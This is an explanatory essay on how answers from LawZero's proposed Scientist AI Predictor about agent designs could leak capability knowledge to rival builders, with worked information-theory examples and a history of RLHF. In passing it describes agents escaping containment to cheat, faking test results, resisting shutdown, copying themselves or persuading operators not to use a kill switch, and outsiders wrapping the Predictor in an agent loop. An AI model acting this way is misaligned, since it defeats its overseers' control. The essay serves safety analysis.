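# Capabilities Spillover from a Predictor That Answers Questions About AI Agent Designs

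## The Predictor and the questions it would be asked

Scientist AI is a research programme to build an AI system that gives honest answers about the world and has no goals of its own. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2018, directs the science at LawZero, a non-profit he founded in Montreal in June 2025. The core component of Scientist AI, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true.

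AI companies are racing to build agents, meaning AI systems that choose actions in pursuit of goals, and nobody yet knows how to make a very powerful one reliably safe. *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (Bengio, September 2026) describes agents that escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and worked together on cyber attacks nobody had asked for. A trustworthy Predictor could help make agents safer, because researchers could describe an agent design and ask whether it would work and whether it would be safe. But a competitor who sees the answer also learns which designs work, and may not care much whether they are safe. This side effect is called capabilities spillover.

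No full-scale Predictor exists, so what follows about its answers is a projection from the published design.

### How the Predictor works

In a simple example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the input is "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the output is a probability, 0.05. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, also compute probabilities, but theirs are for which word comes next in a text. If thousands of people write that the Earth is flat, a language model has to assign that sentence a higher probability. The Predictor has to explain why people wrote it, and a group with a false belief is a much better explanation than a flat Earth, as Bengio put it in a 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours.

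To get this behaviour, LawZero first changes the training data. A processing step turns the raw text into two kinds of record. It enters direct measurements, the outputs of executed code and proven mathematical results as factual statements, and everything else as "communication acts", which record that somebody said something at a certain place and time. Suppose a team claims that its new training method doubles an agent's success on long programming tasks. The dataset would contain the fact that the team made the claim. Whether the method works would be a latent variable, meaning a statement whose truth nobody has directly observed. The Predictor would have to infer its probability from everything else, including other people's failed attempts to reproduce the result.

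The target of training is a Bayesian posterior, which is the set of probabilities one ends up with after weighing all the data. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, describe it without equations, but the equations are short. Each candidate theory *T* of how the world works gets a weight:

P(*T* | data) ∝ P(data | *T*) × 2^(−length of *T* in bits)

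The first factor rewards theories that fit the data. The second rewards short ones, and steeply: ten extra bits cut a theory's starting weight by a factor of 1,024. To answer a question, the ideal Predictor then averages over all the theories instead of picking a favourite:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, *T*) × P(*T* | data)

In a toy example with invented numbers, two theories of why agents fail at long tasks are consistent with the data, and they have weights 0.7 and 0.3. The first gives a new design a 90% chance of completing a task, and the second gives it 20%. The answer is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. A real Predictor could never sum the weighted predictions of every possible theory, so a neural network approximates the sum, and the approximation should improve with more computing power.

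The other big change is in what training rewards. Developers of today's chatbots reward outputs that human raters like, and so reward them for their effect on people. LawZero worries that this teaches a system to steer events. Its example is a footballer who wants to forecast the World Cup accurately, so he predicts that his own team will lose and then throws the game. The Predictor's training signal depends only on a fixed dataset and the starting weights, so the real-world effects of its answers never feed back as a reward. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls this property consequence-invariance. The Predictor can still forecast consequences if asked, including those of its own answers.

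The Predictor is surrounded by ordinary code that people can audit, which LawZero calls the scaffold. The scaffold controls what is released, and its release check can withhold an answer and return "noprediction" when the estimated harm is too high.

### Three uses and two questions

In the 2025 paper Bengio and colleagues propose three uses for such a system:

- a research tool that helps human scientists in fields like medicine
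- a guardrail that estimates whether an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and blocks it if the risk is too high
- an aid to building superintelligent AI (AI that exceeds human intelligence) more safely than people could with the help of agents.

The guardrail gets most of the attention because companies could add it to agents they already have, but spillover becomes a serious problem with the third use. The paper reduces this use to two questions for human scientists to answer with the system's help. Is it possible to design a superintelligent agent that is assuredly safe, or do fundamental reasons rule it out? If it is possible, how can it be done?

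These questions would go to a Predictor because people couldn't trust an agent with goals of its own, which could offer a design containing a back door that no human reviewer would spot. Bengio and colleagues argue that people may need a safe superintelligent agent to defend against a dangerous one, since treaties and regulation reduce the risk of somebody building a dangerous one but cannot remove it. The plan therefore assumes that other people are building agents too.

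There is a practical snag, which is that "how?" isn't a statement. A system that takes statements and returns probabilities can't answer it directly. Researchers would have to propose candidate designs and ask about them one at a time. Each such question is a design query: a question to the Predictor about whether a candidate agent design would work, would be safe, or both. Let D be a full description of an agent, covering its network, its training data and method, and the tools it may use. Three queries about it might read:

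1. An agent with design D would complete this task (for instance, rewriting a bank's payment software without human help).
2. An agent with design D would stay within its limits while attempting the task (touching no machine outside the test network, and stopping on command).
3. An agent with design D would do both.

The second query is of little use alone, because an agent that does nothing passes it. Researchers are looking for designs that score high on the third, and they can't calculate that score by multiplying the first two. Suppose the Predictor returns 0.69 for completing the task and 0.80 for staying within limits. The probability of both could be anywhere from 0.49 to 0.69. It is lowest if the agent completes the task every time it breaks out of the test network, which is the case a safety researcher most wants to know about.

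Bengio told 80,000 Hours that one could ask the Predictor for the probability that an action achieves both the user's goal and a safety goal, and that LawZero wants to build a safe agent of its own out of such questions. Replacing "action" with "design" in his example gives the third query. Humans would not need to write every candidate design by hand. The 2025 paper describes a network that proposes scientific experiments according to how much they would reduce uncertainty. A similar network could plausibly propose thousands of agent designs for the Predictor to score.

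### Why the answers need a model of capability

Nobody has built an agent with design D, so the Predictor has no performance record to look up. It needs theories that connect a design's features to the resulting agent's abilities, such as theories of which training methods produce good long-range planning, how performance grows with computing power, and when an extra tool helps. LawZero expects training to produce such general theories because it considers memorising facts a very inefficient way to predict anything new.

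The second query only concerns safety, but answering it well also requires good estimates of capability, at least for any agent powerful enough to be worth worrying about. An agent that can't find a hole in its test network will stay inside, whatever it is trying to do. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues argue that a dangerous agent needs goals, intelligence and some means of affecting the world, and that losing control of one becomes more likely as skills such as hacking and deception improve. A Predictor that underestimated D's hacking ability would therefore overestimate D's safety.

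The system can also return more than a single number. The 2026 design includes an Explainer, which proposes intermediate statements for the Predictor to evaluate on the way to an answer, and the system can return these statements as an explanation. For a design query, one of them might be "agents with this kind of memory make fewer errors after the first hour". A safety reviewer would want to check that claim, but it would also give a competitor a reason to copy the memory design.

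It is uncertain whether a real Predictor would answer these questions well. There is little evidence about superintelligent agents because none exist. When several theories fit the data but disagree about a design, an honest system should report a probability somewhere in the middle, and an answer of 0.5 is little help to researchers or anyone else. Spillover is a problem only to the extent that the Predictor can answer these questions well.

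### What the 2026 safety argument covers

The 2026 paper contains a theorem about the risk that training yields a dangerous Predictor. "Dangerous" has a specific meaning here. The designers pick a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight, and a Predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it behind the release check raises the log-odds of that event by more than a fixed amount, compared with never answering at all. The bound is:

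P(training yields a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

To define R, Bengio and colleagues group possible Predictors by how far their answers deviate overall from the honest posterior. R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training starts, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a million. (Those two numbers are made up.)

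The case for a small R is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. The paper's example is a Predictor guarding a mental-health chatbot that wrongly approves 100 critical messages to each of 100 users. If each error has a 1% chance and the errors are independent, the probability is 10^(−20,000). The paper presents this figure only to give a sense of scale, which is right because the figure depends so heavily on the independence assumption. The case for a small C is consequence-invariance, meaning that nothing in training rewards the dangerous pattern, so it could become more common only by accident. The paper acknowledges that neither quantity can be computed directly in practice. The theorem takes only a few lines to prove from its assumptions, so the real dispute is about the assumptions.

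For spillover, the argument's exclusions matter more than its bound. The argument covers hidden goals in the Predictor itself. It leaves out honest mistakes due to too little data or computing power, the safety of agents that people build on top of the Predictor, and deliberate human misuse of an honest Predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, repeats these limits in plain language and lists AI safety among the research fields that the system should speed up. According to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026), Bengio also accepts that even a safe method could do harm in the wrong hands.

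The safety case also assumes that a perfectly honest Predictor behind the release check would be safe enough. According to the safety case, somebody must check or assume this for each deployment. Spillover can make this assumption false even when the Predictor's answers are honest and correct, because a competitor gains more from a more accurate answer.

### Spillover, rival builders and the controller

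Here, a design is capable if it would yield an agent that can do the tasks its builder wants done, whether or not the agent is safe. Spillover is the part of a safety-motivated answer that helps someone build more capable agents. For example, a team might ask about five designs, find one that scores well on both capability and safety, and publish the result so that everyone can build safer agents. A company that had planned to test all five could then drop the other four. It could also take the winning design and remove the parts that kept the agent within its limits, if those parts cost money or slowed the agent down.

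In the misuse discussed most in the 2025 paper, a user asks the Predictor how to build a weapon, or turns it into an agent by repeatedly asking what to do next and carrying out the answers. Both require access to the Predictor, but spillover can reach someone who has never queried it and has only read a paper, or hired someone who has read one.

The controller is the person or body that decides who may query the Predictor and what it releases. A rival builder is any developer, company or state outside the controlling group that is competing to build agents. If LawZero were the controller, the rivals would include the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, along with any government running its own programme. The 2025 paper gives profit and national security as motives, and adds that some people want to speed up AI with little regard for the risks.

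But LawZero may not be the controller of a full-scale system. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, a report on the 2025 launch, quotes Bengio as saying that the aim is to demonstrate the method and then persuade donors, governments or AI labs to pay for training at the scale of the leading models. If a lab pays, it could well become the controller, and its competitors would be the rival builders. Who should hold the system is a separate question from how much its answers leak, although it is hard to discuss one for long without the other.

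### Where the programme stands in late 2026

The published work is mostly theory and components. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues reported that researchers had tried the proposed inference methods only on narrow subjects, with theories short enough for networks much smaller than the leading models, and had not yet shown that the methods scale. The 2026 paper specifies what the data-sorting step must do but gives no finished algorithm, and it lists empirical tests of its main assumptions as future work. Still, Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the approach can reuse most of today's methods and won't take a decade.

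LawZero is attracting funding, though not on the scale of the big labs. TRT World reported that it launched with $30 million and over a dozen researchers. Be Giant's more recent article, *How to keep AI in check?*, puts the launch funding at $40 million. Backers of the 2026 paper include the Gates Foundation, Schmidt Futures and the Future of Life Institute. On 27 July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chip maker NVIDIA to train and evaluate core parts of the system at scale. It did not say how large the donation was.

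According to the Be Giant article of 10 November 2026, the latest source on timing, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, and the first job will be the guardrail. LawZero is already researching how to build agents from the Predictor, so its own staff may be among the first with a reason to ask a design query.

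## Why an answer about safety also reveals capability

Because an agent needs skill to break out of a test network, the probability of a breakout is a product:

P(breaks out) = P(can break out) × P(breaks out | can break out)

Suppose the Predictor's answer is 0.20. The second factor can't be larger than 1, so the probability that the agent has the skill must be at least 0.20. Someone who asked only about safety has therefore learned something about the agent's hacking ability. A low answer, such as 0.001, is harder to interpret, because the agent might be too weak to escape, or it might be strong and well behaved.

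An agent needs no skill to cause some kinds of harm. It can wipe a company's database by accident, for example, which a more competent agent might avoid. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, give several examples of safety and capability rising together. For instance, a better model of the world makes an agent more capable and also less likely to cause unintended side effects. In a statement on new Canadian and German funding, quoted in BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, Bengio made the stronger claim that "safety is itself a core capability".

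If the query is "this design would work and be safe", a high probability directly implies that the design is likely to work. Companies would also want these answers. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that companies don't yet know how to stay competitive while strongly guaranteeing safety, and that most would adopt a method that gave them both.

### A worked example with 1,000 designs

Suppose researchers have a list of 1,000 candidate designs, and the Predictor answers every question about them correctly. Suppose also that only 20 of the designs are capable, and 10 of those are safe. Most of the incapable designs are safe too, because they aren't able to do much damage.

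| | Safe | Unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Incapable | 900 | 80 | 980 |
| Total | 910 | 90 | 1,000 |

Before hearing any answers, a rival builder should give each design a 2% chance of being capable. If the Predictor calls a design safe, the chance falls to 10/910, or 1.1%. If it calls the design unsafe, the chance rises to 10/90, or 11%. If the answer is "works and is safe", the chance is 100%.

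Suppose a rival doesn't care about safety and just wants one capable agent. Building designs from the full list in random order, the rival would need about 48 attempts on average to find one (1,001 ÷ 21). Using only the list of unsafe designs would reduce that to about 8, while using only the list of safe designs would raise it to about 83. So a safety team that published the 90 unsafe designs as a warning would save this rival more than four fifths of the attempts.

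### Measuring the leak in bits

Mutual information is the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The unit is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. In this example, mutual information measures how much an answer *A* reveals about whether a design is capable, *C*:

I(*C*; *A*) = H(*C*) − H(*C* | *A*)

H is the uncertainty. For a yes-or-no question whose answer is yes with probability *p*, it equals −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). At *p* = 0.02, H is only 0.1414 bits, because a rival who always guesses "incapable" is right 98% of the time.

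After a safety verdict (an answer that gives only "safe" or "unsafe"), the average remaining uncertainty is:

0.91 × H(10/910) + 0.09 × H(10/90) = 0.91 × 0.0873 + 0.09 × 0.5033 = 0.1247

The leak is the difference, about 0.017 bits per answer. For the joint answer, a "yes" leaves no uncertainty about capability and a "no" leaves 10 capable designs among 990, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.99 × H(10/990) = 0.0806 bits. The leak is therefore 0.061 bits, more than three times as much.

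The average leak from a safety verdict hides a big difference between "unsafe" and "safe". The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a verdict shifts the rival's probabilities, is 0.150 bits for "unsafe" and 0.0036 bits for "safe", so an "unsafe" verdict leaks about 42 times as much. "Unsafe" verdicts make up only 9% of the answers but about 81% of the total leak.

This result depends on the assumption that most incapable designs are safe. The next table changes only how many of the 980 incapable designs are safe.

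| Safe designs among the 980 incapable | Chance of being capable after "safe" | Chance of being capable after "unsafe" | Average leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 1.1% | 11.1% | 0.017 bits |
| 490 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0 bits |
| 98 | 9.3% | 1.1% | 0.014 bits |

If incapable designs are safe as often as capable ones, half the time, the verdict reveals nothing about capability. If only a tenth of the incapable designs are safe, a "safe" verdict, rather than an "unsafe" one, becomes evidence of capability. Which row is realistic depends on the safety standard. An incompetent agent will usually pass a standard like "doesn't escape" but fail one like "runs a chemical plant for a year without an accident". The joint answer reveals 0.061 bits about capability in every row, because it depends only on the 10 designs that are both capable and safe.

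Bits don't measure value, though, because a barely useful agent counts the same as the best one in the world, as long as both pass the threshold for "capable".

### Why explanations leak more

An explanation of a verdict on one design also gives information about every other design that shares the cause it names. Suppose the Predictor explains one favourable answer by saying that a certain memory module lets agents finish long tasks. Say 40 of the 1,000 designs have this module, including 18 of the 20 capable ones. The rival can then drop the other 960 designs without asking about any of them, and 45% of the remaining 40 are capable. The explanation provides 0.081 bits about each of the 1,000 designs, which is more than 1,000 separate joint answers would provide.

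LawZero wants explanations to be informative so that people can check them. The 2025 plan by Bengio and colleagues has the system look for short explanations that most reduce its uncertainty about the answer. The system's theories consist of causes and effects, and a user can ask for more detail on any step.

Some evidence comes from a much smaller system. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on about 497,000 logged runs of machine-learning programs. Given a program and a description of its data, the model predicts the program's output, including error messages, training logs and the final score. They argue that a predicted score only helps a research agent choose between programs, whereas a predicted error message also helps it repair one. For an agent design, the equivalent of the error message would be a prediction of why it fails, for example because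 it loses track of its plan after an hour.

### Searching for designs with repeated queries

With enough queries, a team can use the Predictor as a search tool. A program proposes many designs, the Predictor scores them, and the team builds only the best few. The results then guide the next round of proposals.

AI researchers are already doing this with weaker predictors. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments? (2026)* describes their motive, which is that many ideas don't improve the score, so a large share of time and computing power goes into experiments that researchers later discard. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the effect of changes to training and inference methods, using 2,653 records of real experiments from nine settings. In one test, the model had to pick 3 of 16 candidate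 changes. When it was given records of earlier experiments from the same setting, the gain it lost by missing the best candidate fell by 58% on average. In a longer search with 24 picks, the best improvement the model found was 15.8% larger when it started with such records.

These experiments mostly used very small AI models, so the percentages may not carry over to frontier agents. But one finding suggests that spillover would be harder to contain. Wang and colleagues compared 13 language models as predictors in one setting, and the weakest model, when given experimental records, ranked the candidates better than the strongest model did without them. In another setting, just 34 records raised the correlation between the predicted and true rankings from 0.48 to 0.62. A rival who obtained a few dozen of the Predictor's answers could plausibly give them to its own language model in place of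 experimental records. The benefit would probably be smaller, because predicted results are less reliable than the measured ones in the study, but the leak could still help the rival assess designs that the answers didn't cover.

The search in *MLE-World* improved mean performance by up to 22.1% on 17 tasks, even though the model mispredicted 22% of program outputs in a separate test. When the model's confidence is low, the method runs the program instead of relying on the prediction. LawZero wants the Predictor to estimate how reliable its answers are, so that it can reject questions when reliability is too low. This is a safety feature, but someone searching for more capable agent designs could use the same estimates to decide which designs to test.

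Predictors are also improving. According to *TasteVal* (2026), models have closed half the gap between the error of a simple baseline, which assumes the next experiment will score the same as the last, and the lowest error any predictor could achieve. If the trend continues, they will close 90% of it by October 2030.

Some of this work is already about agents. *AgentSwift* (2025) describes a search over agent designs guided by a model that predicts how well candidates will perform. *GNNs as Predictors of Agentic Workflow Performances* (2025) and *Multi-View Encoders for Performance Prediction in LLM-Based Agentic Workflows* (2025) do something similar for workflows, which are arrangements of language-model calls and tools. These models answer a version of "would this design work?" for a limited space of designs, mostly ways of connecting existing models. A full-scale Predictor would cover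 much more.

A searcher could also extract far more than 0.061 bits per answer by asking about groups of designs. The average is so low because most answers about single designs are predictable, but a yes-or-no answer can carry up to one bit. Since the Predictor accepts any statement, the searcher could ask for the probability that at least one of designs 1 to 500 works and is safe. If the probability is high, the searcher next asks about half of that group, and if it is low, about half of the other group. As long as the probabilities are close to 0 or 1, 10 questions are enough to find one of the 10 winning designs, and only the last question is about a single design.

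Judging each kind of answer separately would underestimate the leak, because the answers reveal more in combination. If the rival sees both the safety verdict and the joint answer for each design, the average leak is 0.096 bits, more than the two separate leaks added together (0.078 bits). The extra comes from designs that pass on safety but fail the joint question, since the rival can infer that these are incapable.

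When someone searches thousands of designs for the highest scores, the top results will include a disproportionate number that the Predictor has overrated. Bengio described a similar problem to 80,000 Hours, in which a clever agent finds proposed actions that a guardrail wrongly approves. Overrated designs probably hurt the safety team more than the rival. A rival that builds a design with overrated capability sees it fail and moves on, having lost one training run. But an agent whose safety was overrated may behave well in every test and cause trouble later.

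### Building an agent around the Predictor

Someone with query access could also skip the design work and use the Predictor itself to choose an agent's actions. This takes a fairly simple loop of ordinary code:

1. List some possible next actions.
2. For each one, ask the Predictor for the probability that it leads to the goal, given everything that has happened so far.
3. Carry out the action with the highest probability, record the result and start again.

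A program that loops through a task of 50 steps, asking the Predictor about 20 candidate actions at each step, would make 1,000 queries. The Predictor remembers nothing between queries, but the program can still work because it keeps the record itself. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues note that a user could build such a loop by accident. They also warn that asking for action plans can bring back the dangers of goal-seeking systems, even without any reward in training. Picking the plan most likely to succeed can have much the same effect as maximising a reward.

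LawZero's planned agent would work in much the same way, with an added question about safety. In the 2026 interview, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours mentioned the criticism that this makes the Predictor too easy to convert into an agent. Bengio replied that the agent could keep some of the Predictor's safety properties. It would use one network both to choose actions and to estimate harm, and training would stop it from choosing actions that exploit errors in its harm estimates.

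That is a reasonable answer for LawZero's own agent, but neither it nor the 2026 safety argument of Bengio and colleagues covers an outsider who asks only about the goal and not about harm.

An agent of this kind needs access to the Predictor for as long as it runs, so the controller could shut it down by cutting off the queries, whereas a leaked design can't be taken back. However, the outsider could record the chosen actions and train a separate network to imitate them. If the imitation worked well enough, the outsider would no longer need the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues propose a similar technique, called distillation, for making narrow scientific tools from a more powerful Scientist AI.

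### Which questions leak the most

The table below ranks design questions from least to most entangled with capability. The order is based on the arguments above, since there are no measurements for a full-scale Predictor.

| Question | What a rival learns about capability |
|---|---|
| Can any superintelligent agent be assuredly safe? | Almost nothing, because the answer singles out no design |
| Would this test catch an agent that hides its goals? | Little about which designs work |
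| Is this design safe? | A little on average, and often more if the answer is no |
| Why does this design break its limits? | Which parts give the agent its skills, and sometimes how to fix a fault that hurts performance |
| Would this design work and be safe? | That it works, if the answer is yes |
| Which training steps would produce an agent that works and is safe? | How to build one |

Impossibility results are at the top because an answer that applies equally to every design can't help anyone choose between them. Hendrycks and Mazeika count finding dead ends among the useful things safety research can do. Narrower results can do more harm. Suppose the Predictor concludes that no agent with long-term memory and unrestricted internet access can be made safe. A careful builder will drop that whole class of designs, but a careless one may read the result as a warning like the one in the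 first worked example and explore that class first.

A diagnosis of an agent's failure is more useful to builders when the fault makes their product worse. Anyone who sells agents would want to know why an agent fakes its test results. An agent that resists being switched off may do its job well until someone tries to switch it off, so a careless builder has little reason to fix it. But an explanation of that resistance could still reveal how the agent plans so well over the long term, which the builder would want to copy.

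Training recipes are at the bottom. A user could assemble one by asking about each step in turn.

### Is any safety knowledge nearly free of capability?

Hendrycks and Mazeika think that some safety research can avoid improving general capabilities, and they advise safety researchers to concentrate on that work. They divide truthfulness into accuracy, calibration and honesty. Because more accuracy means more capability, they recommend working on calibration and honesty instead. (A system is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the statements it considers 70% likely are true.) They also point to anomaly detection, which identifies unusual inputs, where their data suggest that progress is possible without much gain in general accuracy.

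The calibration example looks weaker now than it did in 2022. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest checking for side effects by measuring whether a method improves general performance, such as image recognition accuracy or Atari scores. Better calibration could pass that check and still speed up capability research, because Ko and colleagues use their model's confidence to decide which programs to run. A single model's test scores wouldn't show this benefit, because it goes to whoever is searching for the next model.

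A better candidate is a safety standard unrelated to competence, such as whether a switch cuts the power to an agent's computers within a second of an operator pressing it. The switch works equally well on strong and weak agents, so a verdict about it reveals nothing about capability, as in the middle row of the second table. But a strong agent might copy itself to another machine first, or talk the operator out of pressing the switch. To rule that out, the Predictor would have to estimate how good the agent is at hacking and persuasion, and its answer would again reveal capability. Some safety knowledge therefore reveals almost nothing about capability, but it doesn't settle whether a powerful agent is safe.

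## What earlier safety research gave to capabilities

Safety research has already helped make AI more capable. The best-known case is the training method behind ChatGPT, though people in the field still disagree about how much it sped up AI development. A few cases like this, and some measurements of how closely safety and capability are correlated, are the nearest thing to evidence on how much a Predictor's answers would advance capabilities.

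### Capabilities externalities

Hendrycks and Mazeika use the term "capabilities externalities" for gains in general capability as a side effect of pursuing a safety goal. They propose judging safety work by its safety-capabilities ratio, meaning how much it improves safety compared with how much it improves capability.

A fair comparison has to subtract the safety gains that would have come anyway, because more capable models do better on many safety tests without any safety research. Hendrycks and Mazeika give no formula for this, but a simple one would be:

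extra safety = ΔS − *b* × ΔC

ΔS and ΔC are the changes in safety and capability, and *b* is the safety gain that usually comes with one point of capability. If *b* is 0.5, a method that adds 2 points of safety and 4 points of capability provides no extra safety, because ordinary progress of 4 capability points would have added the same 2 points of safety. If the method added no capability, both points of safety would be extra.

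Their checklist, the X-Risk Sheet, has 15 questions for researchers to answer about their own paper. Six of them deal with the balance between safety and capability:

- How does the work improve safety more than capability?
- How could it speed up capabilities or bring the risks closer?
- Does it make progress on tasks that capability researchers already study?
- Does it help research towards general goals, such as prediction, planning or research itself?
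- Does the ability in question depend heavily on general intelligence?
- Does safety improve only along with, or because of, other capabilities?

One completed sheet covers a paper on trojans, hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a neural network and sets off with a secret trigger. According to the sheet, the method only finds and removes trojans, so it is unlikely to improve general capabilities. The worst side effect it lists is that armed forces might trust AI more and put it into weapons. On another sheet, for a proof that optimal agents tend to seek power, the answer to the same question about side effects is "N/A". The checklist's usefulness depends on how willing researchers are to imagine how others might use their work.

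Scientist AI would do badly on the question about general goals because the Predictor is a general prediction system. Its developers would have to argue that the safety benefits outweigh this.

Some safety researchers say they have to advance capabilities to study long-term problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that plenty of other people are already advancing capabilities, so safety researchers can wait and use the results.

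### Which safety tests track capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked how far common safety tests measure anything besides capability. Hendrycks was one of the researchers. They worked in three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They did the same for 27 base models, which have had no chat training.
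2. They put the scores on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination that best separated the models. This gave each model a single capability score, which captured 70.8% of the variation among the chat models and 78.3% among the base models.
3. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, with higher scores meaning safer, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

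Ren and colleagues treat any correlation below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. The table shows selected results for chat models.

| What the test rewards | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Knowledge of moral norms | ETHICS | 82.2% |
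| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Graduate-level science (used in research on supervising AI) | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Equal treatment of groups in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Confidence that matches accuracy | RMS calibration error | 20.1%* |
| Resisting computer-generated jailbreaks | GCG | −28.4% |
| Ethical behaviour in text adventures | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
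| Not echoing the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

*Correlation with accuracy on a general knowledge test.

Ren and colleagues found that scores on about half of the safety tests they examined correlated closely with capability. They call it safetywashing when someone presents a capability gain as safety progress, for instance by training a larger model and reporting its higher TruthfulQA score.

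Small differences between tests can greatly change how strongly they correlate with capabilities. The Brier score, another common measure of calibration, has a 95.5% correlation with accuracy because its formula rewards both accuracy and calibration. Ren and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure these correlations, since predictions based on plausible verbal arguments are often wrong.

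For spillover, a strong negative correlation is as revealing as a strong positive one. If two scores follow a joint bell curve with correlation *r*, the information that one gives about the other is:

I = −½ log₂(1 − *r*²)

If we convert the rank correlations to ordinary ones, a model's score on the biological weapons test gives about 1.1 bits of information about its capability, and its score on the jailbreak test gives about 0.07 bits. A model that fails the weapons test is therefore probably capable.

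These figures probably overstate what a rival would learn about designs at the frontier. The models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B, and almost any test can distinguish models that different. A rival would want to choose between designs of similar strength, where the correlations would probably be weaker. The figures also don't show that work on a safety test makes models more capable. A larger model may do better on TruthfulQA even if work on TruthfulQA has never made a model more capable.

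The models are also old by now, and Ren and colleagues advise rechecking the correlations as training methods change. In 2025, Ren and others released MASK, a test designed to separate honesty from accuracy. MASK counts a model's statement as a lie if it contradicts the belief the model reports when not under pressure. A research proposal reprinted in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) cites the finding that honesty on MASK does not improve as models get larger. This fits the 2024 pattern, in which scores on tests of what a model knows correlated with capability much more closely than scores on most tests of how it behaves.

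### Human feedback and ChatGPT

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers and say which they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. Developers then train the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

Hendrycks and Mazeika warned in 2022 that training on user preferences could improve general capabilities, since users prefer smarter models. Late that year, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with RLHF. Analysts at UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

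Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023) defends his work on RLHF between 2017 and 2020. He rejects the claim that RLHF research did harm overall, though he doesn't think it is automatically good for safety. He argues that training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well as RLHF, and that other people would have developed RLHF anyway as it became more important. He also expects capability gains from safety research to be a small part of total progress, because safety researchers are few, aren't trying to speed up capabilities, and work in a field where extra people bring diminishing returns.

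A critic in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities as about $10 billion of extra investment, and credited at least half of its impact to RLHF. The two disagreed about what would have happened without the safety researchers:

| | Critic | Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| Would others have developed RLHF? | Doubtful, since the only labs using it had close ties to safety researchers | Very likely, including the team that built ChatGPT |
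| Would another training method have worked? | Much less well, and with less control over what the chatbot said | About as well, if trained on good dialogues |
| Would the investment boom have come anyway? | Much of it depended on ChatGPT | Yes, probably by the release of GPT-4 |

Part of the disagreement turned out to be a misunderstanding. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, which makes $10 billion only 2–5% of it, and Christiano said he could probably accept that. He roughly guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human abilities across the board) by 1–4 weeks. The critic estimated 8–16 weeks, partly because this money would go more directly into building such systems. Of the delay from ChatGPT as a whole, the critic would attribute at least 4–8 weeks to RLHF, while Christiano's view implies much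 less than 1–4 weeks. The critic also worried about drawing more companies into the race, which an estimate in weeks doesn't fully capture.

The evidence available at the time couldn't settle this. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 on answers that people had rated highly, and had used RLHF to train its successor, text-davinci-003. Christiano had seen comparisons suggesting a real but modest improvement. Other participants in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* pointed out that the two models might also differ in their training data. A little later, the critic cited Microsoft's erratic Bing chatbot, Sydney, as proof that a chatbot without RLHF wasn't commercially viable, but the claim that Microsoft hadn't used RLHF was another writer's guess.

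One commenter argued that Christiano's work on RLHF was neutral for safety if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and harmful if they wouldn't have. The reply was that timing matters even for things that would have happened eventually, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. The same applies to a Predictor, since a rival who would have found a design two years later still gains two years if the design leaks.

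In the comments, Christiano also said the objection he found most convincing was that safety researchers could have waited for somebody else to develop RLHF and worked on other things in the meantime. The safety methods he hoped to build on RLHF mostly didn't work with models as large as GPT-3, and only began to work later. He had expected some of them to work with models about 100 times smaller than they needed. A Predictor could cause the same timing problem if its answers help rivals immediately but the safety work those answers make possible has to wait for stronger models.

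Christiano argues that safety research makes up a small share of progress. That argument is much weaker when applied to a Predictor, because a small team could use one to assess thousands of designs.

It is hard to generalise from RLHF. People argue about it because ChatGPT was a huge success, and safety projects that did not advance capabilities get little attention. But companies rarely publish which safety findings helped their products, so there may be other cases that outsiders never hear about.

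### Automated safety research in 2026

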